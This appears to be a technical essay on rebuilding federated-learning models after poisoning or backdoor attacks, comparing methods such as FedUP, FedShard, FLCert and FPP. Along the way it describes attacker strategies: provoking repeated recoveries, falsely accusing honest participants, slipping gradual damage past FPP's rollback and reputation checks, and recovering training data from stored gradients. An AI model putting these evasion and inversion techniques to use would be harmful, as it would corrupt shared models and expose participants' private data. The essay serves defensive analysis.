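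Overestimating is therefore the safer mistake when participants have similar data and the variance is small. When their data differ, overestimating does more harm, because a cautious rule ignores many honest updates that merely look unusual. The analysis covers only untargeted attacks, so it gives no setting that would keep out a backdoor.

### Removing an honest participant

Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP, their pruning method, in a model that classifies photographs. They had the server treat one honest participant as an attacker and run the usual repair.

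| Data | Participants | Accuracy on the removed participant's data, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 10 | 99 → 86 | 76 → 76 | 2 |
| Similar | 20 | 98 → 83 | 75 → 74 | 3 |
| Heterogeneous | 10 | 91 → 80 | 75 → 74 | 2 |
| Heterogeneous | 20 | 87 → 82 | 75 → 73 | 5 |

Test accuracy fell by two percentage points at most, and Romandini and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited and recoverable. The fall from 99% to 86% on the removed participant's photographs is less serious than it looks, because the model had trained on them and largely memorised them. That is why it had scored 99% on them and only 76% on new ones. After the removal, it still did better on them than on the test set. The researchers would have needed new photographs from the same source to find out whether the removed participant would be worse off.

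The test also removed only one honest participant at a time, and the others could supply similar examples. Cao and colleagues removed up to half of the honest participants. FedRecover still matched retraining, but the retrained model had lost the same participants. The comparison therefore shows that FedRecover can match retraining with fewer honest participants, but it doesn't show whether losing their data made both models worse.

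### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test scans show a rare disease. The original model detects 90 of them, and the rebuilt model detects none. Overall accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

If three hospitals hold all the training examples of a disease and the server removes all three, no recovery method, including retraining from scratch, can restore the model's ability to recognize it, because the remaining participants have no examples of it. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest participants at random would remove all three only once in 8,000 cases. But if it flags them because their scans look different from everyone else's, it may well flag all three together. The same hospitals may also hold the only test scans of the disease, in which case no test would reveal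 the loss.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research by Touat and colleagues, who found that classical robust methods filtered out honest participants with statistically rare data, which particularly affected minority groups. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) examined a case in which an attacker and ten honest participants all held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which were rare in the training data. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, excluded the attacker but also tended to prevent the model from learning about those planes from the honest participants.

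Measuring each class separately reveals such losses. *BOBA* (2022) measures *recall*, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly, and reports the largest drop in any class compared with plain averaging. With no attackers present, models trained with the median or Krum failed completely on some classes. Multi-Krum usually had good overall accuracy but still lost noticeable recall on some classes. These rules discount participants round by round instead of removing them permanently, so the results are only indirect evidence about a rebuild.

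Defences against backdoors can also make a model more biased. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) tested the defence RLR on clothing images and photographs. RLR made the backdoor much less successful but increased the model's bias, and the increase was larger when participants' data differed more.

Malkani's *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) measures the effect of losing data most directly, using medical datasets split by their real hospitals or regions. For each attack by a hospital, he also trained a model without that hospital, keeping the random batches the same for everyone else. The difference in performance between this model and one trained with everyone honest shows how much the hospital's data contributed. Any further drop in performance under attack is damage from the malicious updates.

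In a dataset of skin lesion images from six centres, the largest centre holds 53% of the training images. Leaving it out lowered balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes, by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points. When it attacked, accuracy fell by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that count every participant equally. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, leaving out the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed it by less than three points. Wrongly removing a participant can therefore do more harm than an untargeted attack that the server already has some protection against.

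Malkani also found that unusual participants are not always small. In the heart-disease data, robust rules gave the least weight to the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with only 30 training patients. In the skin data and a breast-cancer dataset, they tended to discount the larger institutions. An operator who protects only small participants could miss the main loss. The models were simple. The skin classifier, for example, trained only one layer on top of a fixed network. A larger network might depend on each hospital's data to a different extent.

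Better screening can reduce the problem. *FUSE* (2026) is designed for systems that deliberately give more weight to participants whom the model serves badly. Their updates are large for a legitimate reason, so size alone doesn't distinguish them from an attacker's. The method uses a small trusted dataset to work out what each update contains, and it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of these participants' honest updates. At the upper end, they would still face nearly twice the 5% risk assumed at the start.

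### Provoking a recovery on purpose

Attackers can also trigger the recovery process deliberately. Romandini and colleagues describe participants who do this to make the model forget useful knowledge, or who do it repeatedly so that training never settles. An attacker with many fake accounts could let the detector catch them one at a time. If each recovery takes three rounds, 20 such accounts can keep the system in recovery for 60 rounds. With full retraining, each account could take up dozens of rounds.

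False accusations are harder to deal with, because the server removes an honest participant and the attacker loses nothing. If a group has six honest participants and four attackers, two wrongful removals leave four of each. Most detectors rely on an honest majority, so each successful accusation makes the next one easier. Attackers may not need a formal way to accuse anyone, since enough of them can mislead a detector such as FLDetector into flagging honest participants.

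In FedUP, only the server can start recovery, and the server must wait a minimum number of rounds between recoveries. Romandini and colleagues suggest ten. If the detector flags more participants during the wait, the server collects their names and removes their influence in a single operation. If three of every ten rounds are recovery rounds, an attacker can disrupt at most 30% of the training.

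The limit also delays justified recoveries. If the detector finds a real backdoor one round after a recovery, the server must wait nine more rounds, and anyone who uses the current model meanwhile is exposed to the backdoor. An attacker could deliberately trigger a false alarm, then launch the main attack during the wait.

The waiting period also complicates FedUP, which compares the attackers' local models with honest ones from the latest round. If the server excludes the new suspects at once, it would have to save their old models for the comparison, because it will have no current ones when the wait ends. If it lets them continue, they can poison the model for several more rounds. Excluding them at once seems safer, and the extra storage is small.

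A theorem in the paper states that FedUP resists this kind of abuse, but the proof only notes that the limit exists, and the experiments don't test repeated triggering. The limit also doesn't protect participants who are falsely accused, since the server will eventually remove everyone on the list.

### Setting the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a participant is an attacker, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of keeping an attacker and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the cost of removing an honest participant. Removal has the lower expected cost if $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}}$, which means

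$$p>\frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For the detector at the start of this section, the probabilities are:

| | Flagged participant is an attacker | Unflagged participant is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attackers among 100 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 20 attackers among 1,000 | 27% | 0.2% |

In a fleet of cars that trains a road-sign model, one car's data is easy to replace, but a backdoor could cause a crash. If the operator judges missing an attacker to be 99 times as bad as removing an honest car, it should remove any car with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. In the larger system, that means removing every car the detector flags, although most of them are honest. In the smaller system, even an unflagged car is above the 1% threshold, so the operator would need further evidence, such as an audit or a second, independent detector, before admitting any car.

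Malkani's measurements allow a rough estimate of the harm from a wrong choice in a medical model. Suppose the suspect is the largest skin centre and the feared attack is untargeted. If the centre is honest, removing it lowers balanced accuracy by about nine points. If it is an attacker, its honest data is lost either way, so keeping it adds only the attack damage. That damage is about three points under rules that count every centre equally, so removal is better only if the probability that the centre is an attacker exceeds 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Under some rules that weight centres by data size, accuracy fell by 16 to 25 points when this centre attacked. With 20 points of damage, the threshold falls to 31%, assuming that removing an honest centre still lowers accuracy by nine points.

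If 2% of a medical network's members are attackers, as in the larger system, a centre flagged by this detector has a 27% chance of being an attacker. That is below both thresholds, so the operator should investigate the centre before removing it. The calculation would change if the operator feared a backdoor, because a few points of average accuracy don't measure the harm an attacker could do by making the model misread a scan.

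Calculating these probabilities requires a known error rate and a reasonable guess at the number of attackers, and most operators have neither. The harm from each mistake also depends on which others have been made. A single missed attacker may be enough to plant a backdoor, and a second may add little. Removing one of three hospitals that have data on a rare disease may hardly matter, but removing all three eliminates the disease from the training data.

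Wrongly removing a hospital is also easier to correct than missing an attacker. The hospital can return after an audit and train the model further, although patients with the rare disease get worse predictions until then. A missed attacker can contaminate the rebuilt model, and the operator may have to start the recovery again. This difference favours temporarily excluding a suspected participant while someone examines the evidence, provided that another participant covers the same cases. The server could ask participants which classes they hold before it decides, but it would have to verify the answers, since an attacker could avoid exclusion by claiming to have the only examples of a rare disease.

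## Can a system be prepared so that a clean rebuild is cheap?

The work a rebuild takes depends largely on choices the operator made before the attack. The operator can organise training so that an attacker reaches only part of the system, and can keep the records that later repairs need. Both measures have drawbacks for the operator even if nobody ever attacks.

### Training in separate groups

Suppose the operator divides 100 participants into ten fixed groups of ten, and each group trains its own model. To classify an input, the server uses the label that most of the ten models predict. The groups never exchange updates, so an attacker affects only its own group's model. When a detector finds an attacker, the server switches off that group's model and retrains it without the attacker. The other models can stay in service meanwhile.

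Three attackers touch at most three groups. In that case 27 of the 97 honest participants have to retrain, which saves 72% of the work. Twenty attackers placed at random spread much further. The chance that a given group contains none of them is

$$\binom{80}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx0.095$$

so on average they touch about nine of the ten groups, and about 70 of the 80 honest participants have to retrain. Most recovery experiments assume at least this share of attackers, and separate groups would save little in them.

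If attackers tend to join around the same time, the operator can do better by grouping participants by the date they joined. Then 20 fake accounts registered in the same week might fill just two groups, and the server could delete both groups' models without retraining anything. But an attacker who knows the rule can spread its registrations over several months to get into as many groups as possible.

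Each model also learns from only a tenth of the participants, which lowers accuracy, especially when participants' data differ widely. If three hospitals hold all the examples of a rare disease, at most three of the ten models can learn to recognise it, and the others will outvote them.

### Groups that merge

*FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) keeps the groups separate only at first. Small groups train on their own, then merge a few at a time until a single group contains everyone. The server saves the models from every stage. To remove a participant, it retrains only the groups that contained that participant, one per stage, and reuses the saved models of the others.

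With 27 participants and three groups merging at a time, there are nine groups of three, then three groups of nine, then one group of 27. Removing one participant affects groups of 3, 9 and 27, or 39 places in total, compared with 81 if everyone repeated all three stages. This makes removal about 2.1 times as fast as retraining. The general formula, if every stage lasts equally long, is

$$r=\frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot P$$

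where $K$ is the number of participants, $R$ the number of groups that merge at a time and $P$ the number of stages. The paper defines $P$ as $K/R$ rounded up, which would give nine stages here instead of three. The formula works only if $P$ is the number of merging steps, which grows with the logarithm of $K$. For 512 participants who merge in pairs, $P$ is 9 and the expected speed-up 4.5. On four image datasets with 512 participants, Wen and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.7 to 4.3. Across all their tests the range was 1.3 to 6.2.

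In a test with 32 participants on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, simple merging made accuracy collapse after each stage. Wen and colleagues therefore merge groups whose updates point in different directions, so that each new group resembles the whole population, and give more rounds to groups with similar members. With both measures, the final model reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary federated averaging.

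Their main aim is fairness. *Performance fairness* means that a removal erases what only the leaver knew without making the model much worse for those who stay. Otherwise participants with similar data might leave too, and others after them. *Efficiency fairness* means that participants who contributed similar amounts cost similar amounts to remove. FATS, an earlier method that also retrains exactly, lets participants join at different times, so latecomers are cheap to remove and early members expensive. In the results for photographs with 512 participants, lower scores are fairer:

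| Method | Average time per removal | Efficiency score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 13,459 s | 75.6 | 6.4 |
| FATS | 8,404 s | 1,081.7 | 6.7 |
| FedEraser | 4,167 s | 41.3 | 9.8 |
| FedShard | 3,361 s | 10.9 | 6.1 |

FedShard assumes that participants ask to leave, and its experiments do not remove attackers whom a detector has caught. The paper's poisoning test involves malicious participants who request their own removal to harm others with similar data. That attack scored 0% against FedShard and full retraining, and 21% against FedEraser.

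After a real poisoning attack, the saving would shrink for the same reason as with separate groups. If a fifth of 512 participants were attackers placed at random, almost every group would contain one by the fourth stage, and the saving would fall from about 78% for a single removal to about 17%.

The published algorithm also loads each affected group's starting model from storage, but from the second stage on, that model already contains the attacker's influence. The server has to recompute it from the retrained groups instead, and the paper's proof that removal is exact depends on that recomputation. Even then, a smaller trace may remain, because the attacker's updates helped decide which groups merged.

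### Predictions that a few attackers cannot change

Training models on separate groups of participants can also limit the damage before anyone detects an attack. Suppose ten such models vote nine to one for a label. Three attackers can change at most three votes, which leaves the result at six to four, but a fourth could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore *certified* against three attackers, meaning it holds whoever they are and whatever they send.

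Cao, Jia and Gong developed this idea for overlapping groups in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). Each model trains on $k$ participants drawn at random from all $n$. Let $p_y$ be the share of models that choose the leading label for an input, and $p_z$ the share that choose the runner-up. With $m$ attackers, the share of possible subsets that contain none of them is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. In the worst case every other model switches from the leading label to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two votes per model. The prediction is safe if

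$$p_y-p_z>2\left(1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right)$$

The largest $m$ that satisfies this is the input's *certified security level*. It differs between inputs because the models agree more on some than on others. The table shows the lead the top label needs with 100 participants.

| Attackers | Lead needed, 10 participants per model | Lead needed, 3 participants per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 6 points |
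| 3 | 55 points | 18 points |
| 6 | 96 points | 34 points |
| 20 | impossible | 98 points |

Certifying a prediction against 20 attackers would require models that each learn from at most three participants and still agree almost unanimously. That may be possible for large hospitals with similar patients, but it is hardly possible for phones.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 participants out of 100, so no server could train a model for each. *FLCert* (2022) instead takes a vote among a manageable number of global models. It calculates the certified level from a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote and an upper bound on the runner-up's share.

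The certificate guarantees that a prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack, though the prediction may still be wrong. An operator can also use this guarantee after an attack. If ten separate models vote nine to one and at most three attackers took part, the vote would have gone the same way without them. The operator could keep answering such inputs while the affected groups retrain, and send close votes to a person.

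Rebuilding takes more work when the subsets overlap. Twenty attackers would affect about 90% of the models, as with separate groups, but each participant belongs to many models and would have to help retrain most of them.

### What stored updates reveal

The archive of updates that FedRecover, FedEraser and Crab rely on also helps an investigator trace an attack to its source, but an intruder who copied the archive could work out some of the participants' data.

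In a very simple model, anyone who sees the gradient can recover the training data by division. Suppose a hospital trains on a single patient, aged 63 with a blood pressure of 140, and the model predicts a risk score from a weighted sum of the two values plus a constant. If the prediction is 0.5 too high and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 31.5 for the first weight, 70 for the second and 0.5 for the constant. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 63 and 140. Larger batches and networks mix many records together and make this harder, but researchers have reconstructed training data from shared gradients alone, as *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) points out.

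If a server discards updates after each round, an intruder can intercept only the updates that arrive during the intrusion. An operator who needs an archive of past updates can encrypt it and keep the key offline until a recovery, or delete old updates and accept that damage from older attacks can't be repaired.

### Why secure aggregation removes the evidence

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In one version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the second round of the one-parameter example, A's update was −1.5, B's was −0.5 and the attacker's was +12. Suppose A and B share the secret 7, A and the attacker share 20, and B and the attacker share 4.

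| | Update | Secrets added or subtracted | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | +7 − 20 | −14.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −7 + 4 | −3.5 |
| Attacker | +12 | +20 − 4 | +28 |
| Sum | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The secrets cancel in the sum, so the server can still compute the average. Real systems draw the secrets from such a large range that the server can't infer anything about an update from its masked number alone. It therefore can't detect that one participant sent +12, and storing the masked numbers wouldn't help it later.

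This rules out most of the detectors and the recovery methods that use stored updates. It also rules out the median and the trimmed mean, which need the separate values. The server can still save every global model and a list of who took part in each round. With these records, it can retrain from scratch, reverse a layer or return to a model from before an attacker joined, as long as some other evidence identifies the attacker.

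*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, concludes that no type of defence handles heterogeneous data, encrypted aggregation, a malicious server and colluding attackers all at once. It also notes that secure aggregation alone does not detect or prevent poisoning.

### Showing the server sums over small groups

As a compromise, the server could receive one sum for each group of five or ten participants. If it draws new groups in every round, it can narrow down the suspects. With one attacker among 100 participants and groups of ten, the first suspicious sum gives ten suspects. Each honest suspect has a 1 in 11 chance of sharing a group with the attacker again in the next round, so on average fewer than one honest suspect remains after two rounds.

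Twenty attackers make this much slower, because an honest participant shares a group of ten with at least one attacker in 88% of rounds. The server then needs about 40 rounds before fewer than 1% of honest participants have been in a suspicious group every time. With groups of five, it needs about ten. Both figures assume that the server recognises every contaminated sum and that the attackers never pause. Changing the groups also weakens privacy, because updates often change slowly and the server could compare overlapping sums to estimate individual updates.

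With fixed groups, FedRecover's estimation formula could in principle treat each group as one participant, because a sum of gradients changes with the model as a single gradient does, with the sum of their Hessians replacing the single Hessian. Groups of ten would shrink the archive to a tenth of its size, and it would reveal less about each person. But to remove one attacker, the server would have to discard the whole group's history, so with 20 attackers it would again lose almost all of the archive.

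### Undoing a bad round without inspecting updates

Fast, Private, and Protected (FPP), the design by Assumpcao and Villas that first appeared at a conference in 2024, avoids individual updates. The server judges each new global model by how well it works for participants, and returns to the previous model if the new one is much worse. In their main experiments, a round works as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to nine participants, chosen at random but with a preference for those with a high reputation.
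2. Each one measures the model's loss on its own data and reports the number.
3. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and restores the approved one. Everyone who trained in the previous round has their reputation multiplied by 0.85.
4. Otherwise the server approves the model and multiplies those participants' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
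5. The six participants with the highest losses train next, since they have most to gain, and the server receives only the sum of their updates.

Honest participants lose reputation when they train alongside an attacker, but regain it in later rounds. An attacker is present in every round it spoils, so its reputation keeps falling and the server selects it less often.

Assumpcao and Villas tested this with 12 participants, one of them malicious, on artificial data with ten numerical features and six classes. The attacker sent either random noise or a reversed gradient. FPP reached about 80% accuracy under both attacks, the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed under the noise. The attacker's reputation settled around 0.05, and honest participants stayed at 0.85 or above. The trimmed mean also reached about 80% under attack, but only about 60% without one. It is hard to see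 why an attack would raise accuracy by 20 points, so differences between single runs in this small experiment may not mean much. A further test with 345 participants measured only training speed and included no attackers.

These attacks were crude, and the settings would allow more effective ones. A bad round multiplies a participant's reputation by 0.85 and a good round multiplies it by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.02, so an attacker who behaves honestly every second time it trains never loses much reputation. The server also accepts any increase in loss below 25% and then uses the higher loss as its new baseline. An attacker who raised the loss by 20% in each of four rounds would double it without triggering a rollback, unless honest training made up for the damage.

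False loss reports could do more harm. If eight participants truthfully report a loss of 1 and an attacker reports 4, the average is 1.33, and the server discards a good model and penalises the honest participants who trained it. Reporting a high loss also helps the attacker get selected for training. The published algorithm does not check for false reports, although using the median of the reported losses would protect against a single one.

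A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy alone doesn't raise the loss, so FPP would accept it. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work. For now, FPP is a low-overhead protection against sudden, visible damage. It works under secure aggregation and needs only one stored model.

### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

After an attack, participants may dispute who sent what, and an intruder on the server may have altered the records. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains a short fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the fingerprint stored in the next one. Hiding the change would require rewriting every later entry, which would change the latest fingerprint. If participants keep a copy of that fingerprint, they can notice when the server has rewritten the log.

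*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* describes several ways to tie updates to such a log. Participants can sign each update, so that nobody else can submit one in their name and they can't later deny having sent it. They can also send a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the update without revealing it. Under secure aggregation, this could preserve some of the missing evidence, because the participant keeps the update and the server keeps the commitment. During an investigation, the participant reveals the update and the server checks that it matches. An attacker could refuse or claim to have lost the file, but the operator could treat that as grounds for exclusion. The system would also need a proof that the committed update was the one added to the sum.

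Some designs keep the log on a blockchain. Carney and colleagues mention DeepChain, which records every gradient update and every aggregation, and BlockFLA, which stores updates on a private chain and handles payments on a public one. They criticise these systems for keeping a permanent record but lacking a specific method of detecting poisoned updates. Storing full updates permanently also makes the privacy problem worse, since every member of the chain may hold a copy and nobody can delete it when a participant leaves. Storing only fingerprints of the updates on the chain avoids this problem.

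Logs can also expose a dishonest server, though the recovery methods in this literature mostly assume the server is honest. According to the survey, a malicious server could change the weights in the average or send some participants a different, backdoored model. Participants could detect the different model by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. For changed weights, the survey points to *verifiable aggregation*, in which the server proves cryptographically that it combined the updates correctly, without revealing them.

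All this takes extra computation, communication and storage, which according to the survey is more acceptable for a few organisations than for large networks of phones. A complete log also proves only who sent an update, so an attacker who signs its poisoned updates correctly looks like any other participant until someone finds a reason to suspect it.

### What incident response guidance covers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts general cybersecurity practice to AI systems. Its stated scope is language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents, and it gives no guidance on federated learning. It does, however, address poisoned training data:

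- Before an incident, keep secure backups of models and regularly test whether they can be restored.
- Before containing an attack, make forensic copies, including copies of the model weights.
- Then remove the poisoned data and roll back to a secure version of the model.
- Recreate or retrain the model from a trusted baseline, and check its performance, robustness and fairness before it returns to full service.
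- Try to reproduce the attack, restore the service in stages and monitor it more closely than usual.

The framework's sample playbook for poisoned training data covers only detection. Software scans the training set for unusual labels or shifts in the data, and a person reviews the results. Several other playbooks, such as the one for attacks on an agent's memory, also cover quarantine and repair.

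A federated operator couldn't follow the first step of that playbook because it has no training set to scan. It also can't delete the poisoned records, only exclude the participants who hold them. The "trusted baseline" is the hardest requirement to apply because the framework gives no method for establishing that a saved model predates the attack, and the initial model may be the only one that certainly does.

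The advice to copy evidence before containment still applies here. FedUP and FAUN both use the attackers' recent models or updates, so a server that excludes the attackers and immediately deletes their files can use neither method. The fairness check could also reveal losses in particular classes caused by wrongful removals.

CoSAI also recommends deciding in advance who may take a model offline, writing responsibilities into contracts and rehearsing incidents every quarter. In a consortium of hospitals, the contract would have to specify who can suspend a member, on what evidence, and how that member can appeal. In a rehearsal, the operator could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the system, time the rebuild, and use the known trigger to check whether the backdoor survives.
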